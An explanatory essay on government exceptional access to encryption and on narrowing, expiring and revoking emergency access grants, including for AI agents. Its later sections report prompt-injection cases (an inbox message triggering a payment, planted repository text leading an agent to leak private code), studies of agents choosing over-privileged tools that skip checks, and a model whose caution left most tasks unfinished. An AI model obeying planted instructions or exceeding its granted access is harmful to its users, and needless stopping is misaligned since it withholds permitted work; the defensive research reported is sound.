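Most of the 15 computer scientists who wrote *Keys Under Doormats* had also worked on a 1997 report about key recovery, a broader term for schemes like Clipper. The 1997 report found that giving police quick, reliable access required keeping extremely sensitive keys available at all times. A dishonest employee could misuse such a key, or hackers could steal it from an honest agency. Many agencies, companies and products would also have to exchange keys and verify one another's requests, which was beyond the technology of the time.

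By 2015, the FBI's director and Britain's prime minister were again calling for access, and Abelson and colleagues concluded that the damage would now be greater. One reason was forward secrecy, in which software deletes each decryption key right after use, so a thief who steals a server's long-term key cannot read messages the server handled last year. Exceptional access to stored messages would require someone to keep a way of decrypting them, so one theft could expose years of conversations.

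Complexity was another concern, since every new feature can interact with others in unexpected ways. In the 1990s, a wiretap law could focus on a few telephone companies with similar equipment. A general rule for the internet would apply to hundreds of thousands of developers, many with no security staff. Testing would be harder too, because the police would usually want to use the feature without the target's knowledge.

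Stored keys would also attract the most capable attackers. Engineers normally protect a very valuable key by keeping it offline or dividing it among several people. Abelson and colleagues argued that both precautions would be impractical because police demand rapid access. The holders of the internet's root key can arrange a meeting before signing with it, but police searching for a kidnapped child would need access immediately.

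"Keys Under Doormats" (2015) suggested that jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle to giving governments access to encrypted data. If a British company must open its messages to the British police, China can demand the same for users in China. The company would then have to decide which governments to trust, and it could lose a market if it refused one.

These objections are strongest against a rule requiring fast access to everything. Abelson and colleagues acknowledged that they had to guess at the requirements, because no government had published a concrete design. They therefore could not rule out a slower or narrower scheme in advance.

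### Salt Typhoon

A 1994 US law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires telephone companies to make their networks ready for court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several of these companies and might have reached the systems that handle wiretap requests.

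The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed the following month that the hackers had copied information subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. The hackers had also stolen many customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. In December, a White House official said that eight US companies had been affected, then raised the count to nine later that month.

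A list of wiretap targets can be more valuable to a foreign intelligence service than the recordings, because it shows which of the service's agents are under suspicion. According to Abelson and colleagues, Chinese hackers obtained Google's database of surveillance targets in an earlier break-in, presumably to learn this.

The Salt Typhoon breach shows that capable attackers seek out lawful-access systems, and that even large, regulated companies can fail to keep them out. It does not prove that stored keys are unsafe in every form, because the companies were carrying calls they could already listen to, and the hackers also exploited ordinary network equipment. Exceptional access would weaken end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. In its guidance after the breach, CISA advised people at high risk to use this kind of encryption.

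### The case for access

Police and governments argue that encryption has put some evidence beyond the reach of any court. A judge can authorize a search of a suspect's home or car, and officers can force their way in if the suspect refuses. With end-to-end encryption, the company has no key to hand over, however serious the crime or strong the evidence. FBI director James Comey said in 2014 that he wanted a "front door" with clear legal rules, and argued that designing access into a product from the start was safer than adding it later.

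Encryption is also much more common than it was in the 1990s. About 70% of popular chat platforms use end-to-end encryption, according to studies cited by the European Commission. Criminals who once needed a special telephone can now often get the same protection from an ordinary chat app. Some of the evidence investigators lose concerns terrorism or the sexual abuse of children, and a message they cannot read may identify a victim who is still in danger.

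The FBI has overstated how much encryption hinders its investigations. In 1992, one of its units warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, and perhaps none. Abelson and colleagues argue that surveillance had instead become far more effective by 2015 because other data had grown. More recently, the FBI claimed that it had failed to open nearly 7,800 locked devices in one year, but it acknowledged in 2018 that it had counted some more than once. The Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

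Still, even 1,000 locked devices could include evidence of serious crimes, and location records do not help investigators when the only proof is a photograph on a phone. The technical objection is that a key created for those cases would put many more people at risk, including people the police never investigate.

### Four narrower designs

Several researchers have tried to design government access without a single key that opens everything. Two of the designs work only on phones the police have physically seized, so they can't be used to secretly read messages crossing a network.

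Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, described one such system in 2018. Each phone encrypts its passcode with the manufacturer's public key and stores the result. Police with a warrant read the encrypted passcode off the phone and send it to the manufacturer, which decrypts it with a private key kept in a vault. Once the police unlock the phone, a chip permanently freezes its contents, so they cannot plant evidence on it or secretly return it to its owner in working order.

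The private key in the vault could still decrypt passcodes from a huge number of phones, and staff might need it every day. The cryptographer Eran Tromer also found a way to trick the police into revealing the passcode to someone else's phone. A criminal could build a fake phone that displays the encrypted passcode from a real one. The police would send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer and type the decrypted one into the fake, which would transmit it to whoever held the real phone. A designer could try to prevent this by making each phone prove its identity, but that would make the system more complex.

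In 2018, Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed a design meant to make mass use impractical even if someone stole the manufacturer's secrets. The phone stores its passcode in a component that its other parts can write to but not read. To get the passcode out, the police need a code from the manufacturer that works only for that phone. They must also physically connect to the component and wait for a set period, such as 72 hours. A thief with every code would still have to take each phone and keep it for days, and its owner would notice.

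The delay makes Savage's design useless in an emergency that lasts only hours. It also gives little protection to a prisoner or a traveller at a border, since a government can easily keep their phone for three days. A flaw in the component might let an attacker skip the wait, and the manufacturer would still face demands for codes from every country where it sells phones.

Also in 2018, Charles Wright and Mayank Varia proposed a design in which nobody stores a key. Software encrypts each message just weakly enough that an enormous computer search can find its key. A government would first spend at least $100 million on a calculation that makes these searches possible, then between $1,000 and $1 million to open each message. There would be no database of keys to steal, and the price would force investigators to choose their targets carefully.

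But anyone who can pay could read the messages, with or without a warrant. The result of the first calculation would also be worth stealing. And the protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. If the cost halved every two years, a message that costs $1,000 to open today would cost about $31 to open in ten years (1,000 ÷ 2⁵). A foreign government could record messages now and open them later for less.

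Matthew Green, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer focused on abuse by the people who hold the key. In their 2021 design, the key works only if the authorities first publish proof that a request follows agreed rules. A rule might require a judge's signature or limit the number of warrants in a year. The proof can leave out the suspect's name, so publishing it would let outsiders count the warrants without alerting the suspects.

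Their simpler version opens only messages sent after the authorities have activated a warrant. Opening older messages would require a form of cryptography that nobody yet knows how to make practical. Even the simpler version depends on people reacting to what they see in a public record. The record would expose a government that issued a million warrants, but it would not stop one that had changed the rules to allow them.

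In 2018, two directors at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discussed having a messaging company secretly add the police to a suspect's chat, according to Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’*. The messages would stay encrypted and nobody would store a master key. But the app would have to hide the extra participant from its user, and an attacker who gained control of that feature could secretly join other people's chats.

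Savage's design looks the most promising of these for seized phones because it limits the damage if the manufacturer's secrets leak. For messages, the public-record design offers the best protection against secret abuse by officials. Neither helps much when countries make conflicting demands, as Apple's experience in Britain shows.

### Apple's dispute with Britain

Apple normally keeps keys to the data that customers store in iCloud, so it can restore their files if they lose a phone and can answer a warrant. Customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection keep the only keys to most of that data on their own devices, so Apple cannot decrypt it for anyone.

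Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister order a company to maintain the ability to comply with warrants. This order is called a technical capability notice, and it does not itself authorize surveillance. The minister must consult the company and conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve that decision. The company can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for complaints about surveillance.

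The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gave Apple such a notice in late 2024 or January 2025, and the Washington Post revealed it in February. The notice required Apple to provide access to protected data belonging to users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. In February, Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection in Britain instead of building a way around it. It first stopped new users from turning the feature on and said it would move existing users off it later, according to The Independent's *Home Office loses bid to keep Apple legal challenge private*.

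According to Silicon UK's *Court Rejects UK Government Bid For Secrecy On Apple Case*, the Home Office argued that it was not seeking blanket access and that each request for an account would need separate legal authorization. It could also point out that Apple had been able to answer such warrants until it introduced the feature. On this view, a company should not be able to change its product to end a power that parliament had granted.

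Critics reply that a notice affects everyone who uses the service, not only the suspect named in a warrant. Strict checks on each warrant therefore would not protect the other users if hackers stole Apple's keys.

US officials also objected to the order, which covered Americans' data, and President Trump compared it to something one hears about in China. On 19 August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. On 1 October, the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued another order in September. The new order covered only British users, according to press reports. On 6 October, the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of "a change in circumstances".

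Apple filed a second claim in July 2026. Two campaign groups, Privacy International and Liberty, were already challenging the notices in a separate case. The government still refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed, although American politicians and anonymous British officials had been discussing one for more than a year.

The tribunal rejected that position on 19 November 2026. Its judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), found that the government had not shown that confirming a notice to Apple would damage national security, and stated that Apple had received one, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. Further proceedings will settle how much of the notice's content can become public.

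The ruling did not decide whether the notice is lawful. Carmichael and colleagues called a planned December 2026 hearing on the main claims impractical, and the parties now aim for the first half of 2027. Advanced Data Protection remains unavailable in Britain, but iMessage and FaceTime are still end-to-end encrypted there, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

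Secrecy made it harder for people outside the government to judge the order. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice-president and the attorney general, but had forbidden the company to discuss the details with Congress. Such secrecy may keep the companies and legislators best placed to point out a technical danger from discussing it openly.

Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reported that a government spokesperson said after the ruling that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police. Martin thought Apple had in effect complied by withdrawing the feature. If so, Britain obtained access without Apple building anything new, but every British customer who wanted stronger protection had to go without it.

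### The European Union's roadmap

The European Union has not settled on a way for police to read encrypted data lawfully. The European Commission plans a Technology Roadmap on encryption to identify methods that also safeguard cybersecurity and fundamental rights. It gave a group that includes specialists in policing, encryption and human rights until 2026 to deliver conclusions. The Commission also wants to fund better decryption tools for Europol, the EU's police agency, to use after 2030.

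Better decryption tools would let the police attack particular devices or files without requiring companies to store a key for every user. But a government that finds a flaw in a popular phone may keep it secret in order to use it, leaving other people's phones open to the same attack.

### The risk before anyone uses the key

Intruders can exploit an access system even if its owner never uses it. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders tapped more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including the prime minister's. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the case in *The Athens Affair* (2007). The network's Ericsson exchanges contained software for lawful wiretaps, but Vodafone had not bought the system for managing those wiretaps. The intruders installed a program that secretly used the wiretap software. Without the management system, Vodafone lacked the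 records that might have exposed the unauthorized taps.

A stored key can be stolen from the moment someone creates it. If thieves have a 1% chance of stealing it in any year, the chance of at least one theft over 20 years is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰), even if the police never use it. Using the key adds to the risk, because staff must take it out, answer requests and handle the results.

The credentials for a break-glass account in a company's safe can also be stolen, but the company bears most of the risk itself and can change them the same afternoon. A phone manufacturer would have to replace a stolen key on millions of devices, and doing so would not protect messages the thieves had already read. Before creating such a key, a designer should weigh the emergencies it would resolve against the harm its theft could do over its whole life. If the harm is greater, it is safer not to create the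 key, even though some emergencies will then have no remedy.

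## Limiting a grant to one task

Designers can limit an emergency grant to a single task and issue it in a form that its holder cannot widen. Without such a limit, a responder who needs one permission gets every permission if the only account in the safe has them all. Similarly, agents with a warrant for one month of a suspect's calls would have received a Clipper chip's unit key, which could decrypt years of them.

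### Permission lists and capability tokens

Most systems attach permissions to identities. For example, a firewall, which controls what traffic may enter or leave a network, keeps a list of administrators and what each may do. When a request arrives, the firewall identifies the sender and checks the list. Each person's permissions usually cover everything their job might require, regardless of their current task.

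A capability token is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. The firewall checks the token and doesn't need to identify the holder, just as a cinema can admit anyone with a valid ticket. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described the idea in 1966. In their design, each running program had a list of capabilities that only the operating system could change, so the program could use them but not create new ones. Tokens sent between computers rely on cryptography to prevent forgery.

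An access list makes it easier to find out who has access, because the owner can read it. A token is easier to issue for one job, since nobody has to create an account or edit a role. The token also identifies which permission a program is using, which matters when the program works for several people at once.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to files in a system directory because it recorded usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory, according to a summary by the Swiss university EPFL.

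A customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* point out that the access check worked correctly. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the billing file, and it could. But the compiler had both its own authority and the customer's, and it used its own to do something the customer had no right to do.

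With capability tokens, the customer would have given the compiler a token for the debugging file instead of the file's name. Customers had no token for the billing file, so they could not have directed the compiler to it. A programmer can get the same protection with permission lists by having the compiler check the customer's rights before each write, but has to remember to add each check.

AI agents can be confused in the same way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes a user who asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user allowed it only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential, so it pays.

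A broad token can give an agent far more access than its task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in repositories. One common type of token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and lets it use them in every repository its user can reach. Summarizing the open issues in one repository takes only two tools, both read-only. In a reported attack, instructions planted in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing what it found. A token limited to reading that public repository would have prevented this, but the user's next task might be to fix a bug, which requires permission to write.

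### How macaroons narrow a right

Attenuation means passing on a narrower version of a right one holds. Macaroons, a kind of token that researchers at Google and their colleagues introduced in 2014, let any holder do this without contacting the issuer.

They use message authentication codes. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short value computed from a message and a secret key. Nobody can compute it without the key or work backwards from the value to the key. Suppose a company's security office shares a secret key K with its firewalls, and wants to turn full network administration into permission to block traffic from 16 addresses on one firewall for 20 minutes, with no right to pass it on. Its software computes a chain of codes, using each result as the key for the next:

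- s₀ = MAC(K, "grant 17: network administration")
- s₁ = MAC(s₀, "only on firewall 3")
- s₂ = MAC(s₁, "only to block traffic by source address")
- s₃ = MAC(s₂, "only 203.0.113.16 to 203.0.113.31")
- s₄ = MAC(s₃, "only until 14:20")
- s₅ = MAC(s₄, "only with the key on laptop 8")

The responder receives the six lines of text and the final code, s₅. The firewall has K, so it can repeat the calculation and compare its result with s₅. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

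A responder who deletes the last line needs s₄, the code for the shorter text, and cannot recover it from s₅. Changing or deleting an earlier line alters every code after it. The responder can easily add a line by using s₅ as the key for another code, but a line reading "any action" would not widen the grant, because the firewall still enforces all the others.

The office has to restrict the token before handing it over. Anyone who receives s₀ can keep the original and use it, even after adding the restrictions to a copy. The firewall must also reject any token with a restriction it cannot interpret, because ignoring the restriction would widen the grant.

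K is also a weak point, because an intruder who takes over one firewall could copy it and create unrestricted tokens for all the others. A separate key for each firewall would limit the damage. Biscuit tokens, a later design, use public-key signatures, so a device can check a token without being able to create one. As with macaroons, later holders can only narrow a token's permissions, according to Surapani and colleagues.

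### What a compromised holder could still do

The table lists the example's grants from broadest to narrowest. "Compromised" covers a dishonest responder, a stolen laptop and an AI agent that has taken instructions from an attacker.

| Grant | What a compromised holder could do |
|---|---|
| Full network administration | Let attackers in, redirect traffic, lock out other administrators, delete logs and create accounts that outlast the grant |
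| Only on this firewall | Let attackers through this firewall or cut off everything behind it |
| Only to block traffic by source address | Cut off customers, suppliers or other responders, but not let anyone in |
| Only the 16 listed addresses | Block those addresses, which does harm if one of them belongs to a customer |
| Only for 20 minutes | The same, but with no new blocks after the deadline |
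| No right to pass it on | The same, but a thief who copies the token cannot use it without the laptop's key |

In this example, most of the protection comes from limiting the action and the addresses. A 20-minute limit on full network administration would achieve little, because the holder could create a permanent account in the first minute. Blocks already in place also remain after the deadline unless the firewall removes them.

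Tying the token to a laptop's key stops other people from using a copy of it, but no token can stop the responder from carrying out somebody else's requests.

The list of addresses must also come from a trustworthy source. If a compromised defender AI supplied it, the token would permit the blocks the attacker wanted.

### The revocable forwarder

The security office may want to cancel the grant before 14:20. With a macaroon alone, it would have to either send every firewall a list of cancelled tokens or change K, which would cancel everyone's tokens.

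A revocable forwarder, a small program placed between the responder and the firewall, makes it simple to cancel a grant early. The responder gets a token for the forwarder, which uses its own token to pass each permitted request to the firewall. The office can switch the forwarder off, after which it refuses all requests, including those from anyone with whom the responder has shared access. A responder who needs help can set up a second forwarder for a colleague and switch it off separately.

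The forwarder works only if the responder has no direct route to the firewall. It is one more program that has to keep running in an emergency, and whoever controls its machine can use its token. For a short, harmless grant, a macaroon that expires may be better. A forwarder is worth the added risk of failure when the holder could do serious damage before a macaroon expired.

### Predicting what an AI agent's task needs

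Limiting a grant to one task requires deciding which permissions the task needs. Traditional designs trust the holder of a token to narrow its permissions before passing it on. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) argues that an AI agent should not make this decision, because the agent may be compromised or misaligned, and assigns the decision to separate software.

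Noyan tested the idea on 600 office tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Each task came with a list of the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. A fixed limit for each department removed permissions that its staff never needed. A small language model, trained on 500 of the tasks, then read each of the remaining 100 and predicted which permissions to grant.

Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so granting all 15 gave a score of 31. The department limits alone cut the score by 27.9%, and adding the model's predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%. This suggests that job-based permissions give an agent far more access than a typical task needs.

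But a system can also raise its score on this measure by refusing permissions that a task needs, and one that refused every permission would score 100%. With both limits in place, 23% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Because there were so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%. No setting met the standard for real use that Noyan had set before the experiments, which required high precision and allowed fewer than 10% of tasks to lose a needed permission.

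Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, withheld a needed permission less often than the small model (11% of tasks versus 21% at the same setting), but granted an unnecessary one more often (42% versus 23%).

These tasks were all routine and legitimate. Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who can add text to a task description could get the model to grant too much access. Emergencies would probably be harder, because they are rare in training data and a hurried request such as "get the network back" gives little detail about the work.

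### AI agents that choose more power than they need

An agent with several permitted tools may pick one that is more powerful than the task needs. Yang, Bu and colleagues measured this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), using 544 simulated tasks. In each task, the agent had three ordinary tools and three with wider powers, and any of the six could do the job. One task was to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools made the change through the personnel system, while a more powerful one skipped that system's checks by writing directly to the database.

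The ordinary tools at first returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool while an ordinary one remained untried. Six of the 11 language models did this in more than 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 did it in only 53 tasks. It used the powerful tool immediately in 5 of them, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

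Training agents to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It lowered one model's rate from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised another's from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, but the best of three small models still had a rate of 19%.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks on eight models and got very different rates for some of them. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 55.9% to 12.9% and DeepSeek-v3.2's from 31.8% to 18.6%, putting both below the 30% line. The count of six models therefore depends partly on how the researchers ran the test.

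The original measure also leaves out many avoidable uses of powerful tools. It doesn't count a use that comes after all three ordinary tools have failed once, even though retrying any of them would have worked. Kimi K2.5 had a rate of 18% on the original measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87% of tasks.

When Parkinson and colleagues labelled each tool with its level of power, premature use of powerful tools fell by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, the agents mainly tried more ordinary tools before using a powerful one anyway. Labels worked better with an instruction to prefer low-privilege tools and retry ones that failed. With both, Qwen3.5-397B finished 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%.

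Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but its caution left most tasks unfinished. Without extra instructions, it completed only 19.9% of them. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. A defender AI that did this could fail to respond to an attack.

Another benchmark, *FORTIS* (2026), found that models tend to respond to a request with several targets by using a tool that covers everything, even when they could use a narrow tool repeatedly. An agent asked to block 16 addresses might similarly replace the firewall's entire rule set.

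Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of tasks when everything worked, and did so prematurely in 56.6% when the ordinary tools failed at first. These were simulations, and developers have since released newer models, but a defender AI should expect tools to fail during an attack. Leaving the powerful tools out of the grant is safer than relying on the agent to avoid them.

### When the emergency does not fit the grant

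Narrow grants require someone to predict what the responder will need. In the firewall example, an attacker blocked at 16 addresses can move to a seventeenth. The responder's token is still valid but no longer helps, so the responder has to find an approver again while the attack continues.

It might be better to limit the harm a token can do than to predict what responders will need. The token could allow its holder to block up to 200 outside addresses, except those on a protected list of customers, suppliers and the responders' own connections. A compromised holder could do more damage than with the fixed list, but could not let anyone in or cut off the protected addresses.

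Organizations can also prepare several grants for different kinds of emergency and use drills to find out what each grant lacks. Some emergencies will still fit none of them. The organization then has to either add a broader grant with a stricter approval rule or accept that it cannot respond to every emergency.

### Harmless permissions that combine

Suppose an office has two internet connections, each with its own firewall. Permission to block all traffic on one connection is tolerable because the other still works, but someone with both permissions can cut off the office. If each firewall checks only the token it receives, neither will detect that the same person holds both permissions.

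For AI agents, the usual example of risky combined access is an agent that can read private data, read text from untrusted sources and send messages out. An attacker can plant instructions in the text that may lead the agent to send out the data. Surapani and colleagues judge limits on combined access to be the least satisfied of their seven requirements for agent permissions.

Noyan tried rules that removed one permission from each forbidden pair before a task began. The rules made no difference when the prediction model was working. Without the model, they reduced the risk score of three departments' limits by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not use both permissions in the forbidden pair. It would make more sense to wait until an agent has used one permission and then refuse the other, but Noyan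 did not test this.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose such a check as part of a design that also uses time limits and privilege budgets. Their system would keep counting a permission after the agent had returned it, because the agent may remember what it read. An agent that had read private code and untrusted text could not then publish anything in the same session. This rule would also block legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner approved an exception. Their worked example uses invented settings and does not test the design.

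Checking combinations requires a shared record of what each holder has used. The firewalls would have to check that record before accepting a token, so they could no longer work independently when the network failed. For most grants, checking the combination when issuing the token is probably enough, and the shared record can be reserved for the few pairs that could do lasting harm.

### Credentials outside the token system

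A narrow token does not limit a holder who also has the administrator's password. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's guarantees hold only if every route by which an agent can act passes through the issuer. They call this their most demanding assumption. A tool may contain a saved password that the issuer has no record of. Surapani and colleagues also warn of "shadow agents", unregistered automated programs that may use shared keys or credentials stored on an employee's computer.

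Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four widely used open-source agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. All four enforced file-access limits at the same privilege level as the software that processed incoming messages, so an attacker who gained control of that software might also be able to get around the limits.

The most direct remedy is to make the firewall reject every change that does not come through the forwarder, and to replace any passwords that people or programs used before. The break-glass account in the safe remains a deliberate exception. Staff can test the setup by trying to change the firewall from the agent's own machine without a token, using every credential they find there.

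## Making temporary access end

The responder's token in the firewall example stops working at 14:20, even if everyone has forgotten about it. An administrator's password works until somebody changes it, even if the company meant the access to be temporary.

### How access expires

The simplest way to end access is to write an end time into the credential. Every system that receives the credential compares that time with its own clock, so nobody has to send a message when the time is up. Access ends even when the network is down, as long as the clocks are right. A holder who needs longer asks the issuer for a new credential.

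Ending access early is harder, because the revocation has to reach every system that would accept the credential. Systems can check with a central service each time someone uses the credential. This makes revocation fast, but nobody can use the credential while the service is unreachable.

As a compromise, a system may check whether access is still valid only every few minutes. Suppose a firewall checks every five minutes and an AI agent can make ten changes a second. If the security office revokes the agent's access just after a check, the agent can make another 3,000 changes (10 × 300 seconds) before the next check. Requests already on their way may also go through. The office can measure this delay by revoking a test credential and trying it repeatedly until every system refuses it.

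A designer also has to decide what happens when the check gets no answer. Web browsers face this choice with certificates, which let a browser confirm that it has reached the real site and which the issuer can revoke. *Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chrome and Edge did not check whether a site's certificate had been revoked. Browsers that did check often accepted the certificate if no answer came, so an attacker who controlled the connection could get a revoked certificate accepted by blocking the check. Refusing the certificate would be safer, but then a failure of the checking service could make many sites unreachable.

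The industry has responded by making certificates expire sooner. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum (2025), a body of certificate issuers and browser makers, adopted a schedule that cuts the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025) sets out the steps. According to the certificate vendor DigiCert, certificates that last seven days or less do not have to support revocation checks.

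An end time does not limit a session if the system checks it only when the session starts. *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) found that browsers resumed earlier connections without checking whether the certificate had since expired. A malicious server could keep extending such a session. Similarly, an administrator who signs in one minute before an emergency grant expires might stay connected all night. The system should close open sessions when the grant ends or recheck the grant before each action.

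### Access that nobody removed

Many credentials have no end time, so they last until someone revokes them. For *Keys on Doormats* (2026), Demir, Vekaria and colleagues searched about 10 million websites for keys that give programs access to services such as cloud storage and payments. They found 1,748 working keys that anyone could copy from a web page. The keys had been public for an average of 12 months and a maximum of 60, which was as far back as the researchers looked.

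They then emailed the owners. Within two weeks, half of the exposed keys had disappeared from the pages, but the number that still worked had fallen by only about 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After 172 days, 660 still worked, or 56% of the original number. Some owners may never have read the warning. Others may have thought that deleting the key from the page was enough, although anyone who had copied the key could still use it.

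People also forget the access they give to apps. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 214 Google users, of whom 143 had connected at least one outside app to their account. The apps had held their access for an average of 285 days. A third of the 143 users could not remember authorizing at least one of the apps the researchers asked about, and about four in five rarely or never reviewed their list of connected apps. Some had deleted an app from their phone and were surprised that it could still reach their Google account.

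Cloud accounts accumulate unused permissions too. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) studied cloud applications built from many small functions. Those whose rules contained wildcards, symbols that stand for every action or every resource, could have given up 99.02% of their permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite a similar figure from an analysis that Microsoft publicized in 2023, in which accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held. Such percentages are easy to reach because one wildcard can cover thousands of actions that nobody intended to use. An intruder who took over one of these accounts could still use those permissions.

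The evidence on forgotten file shares comes from demonstrated weaknesses rather than counts of cases. *Beyond the Scope* (2025) describes a malicious add-on that creates a file called salary-report-2024.pdf in a team's workspace and shares it with an attacker. If a user later replaces that file with the real report, the new file inherits the sharing settings, even if the team has removed the add-on. *Revealing the Weaknesses of File Sharing System on Cloud Storages* (2020) reported that people could still open shared Google Drive files after the owner had moved them to the trash.

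Outsiders can't easily count orphaned accounts, which remain active after their owner leaves an organization. Web certificates present a closely parallel problem that is easier to measure because issuers publish records of them. When a web address changes hands, the previous owner may still have a certificate that works until it expires. Ma and colleagues found this happening to about 1,200 addresses a day. Another 7,700 addresses a day left a hosting company that still held a valid certificate for them. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) reports that hosting companies typically do not revoke the certificate when a customer leaves.

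Ma and colleagues also simulated what would happen if every certificate expired after 90 days instead of up to 398. In their abstract, they report a 75% drop in this kind of leftover access. In their introduction, they report a 29% to 67% reduction in days of exposure and call their estimates optimistic. Even a 29% reduction is large for a change that does not require former owners or hosting companies to remember anything. The emailed warnings about exposed keys, which relied on people acting, led to only a 26% reduction in two weeks.

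### One-off approvals that become permanent

AI agents often ask their users for permission before acting. Clicking "yes" can create a permission with no end date, even though it feels like a decision about one action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems for managing agents' permissions. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions.

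They also tried commercial products in May and June 2026. In Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder once a user had granted it. A new session started without the access, but an old session still had it when the user reopened that session.

The figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that many users prefer lasting permission. Claude Code is an agent that writes software and runs shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything the user can do on the computer. In June 2026, 49.5% of its active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Only 5% of users allowed every command outright. Another 43% allowed any command that started a programming language such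 as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can run other commands.

Sixty-two percent of users had at least once turned on bypass mode, which skips the permission prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Bypass mode was on from the start in 25% of interactive sessions.

Anthropic used these data, along with a test of whether people notice dangerous commands, to justify making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its plans from August 2026. In this mode, software, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. The figures come from the company's own records and support a decision it was announcing, so independent measurements would be valuable. They also don't show how much danger the rules created. For example, the settings published in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) allow most shell commands without approval, but they block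 common download tools and turn on a sandbox, which limits what the commands can reach.

Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules but doesn't delete them, so they apply again if a user switches to another mode. A company that changes its approval process should therefore look for old permissions that the new process has only suspended.

### Why people leave access in place

Removing a permission can break something. A website may use one key for several purposes, and nobody may know which of them will stop working without it. An administrator who removes the key is easy to blame if the payment page then fails, whereas leaving it in place does no harm unless a thief finds it, perhaps years later.

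People may also misunderstand what the old permission allows. Demir and colleagues warned a developer of radio-transmitter software for drones and toys that one of his keys was public. He replied that the key only allowed reading public code, but then checked and found that it gave full access. A thief could have used it to tamper with the software that manufacturers installed in their products.

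Often, nobody is responsible for removing access. *When Digital Trust Breaks* (2026), published by the trade publication Security Boulevard, says that security, platform and application teams may each assume another team is looking after certificates. This confusion delayed the response to Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 that could expose servers' private keys. Many organizations had no record of where their certificates were and had never practised replacing them, so some servers ran with possibly stolen keys for months, according to DigiCert (2026).

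A manager can renew an account in seconds, but reviewing it means finding out what the holder did and whether the work still requires access. Microsoft warns that teams give an AI agent a broad administrator role to get a pilot project running, then never narrow the role once the project works.

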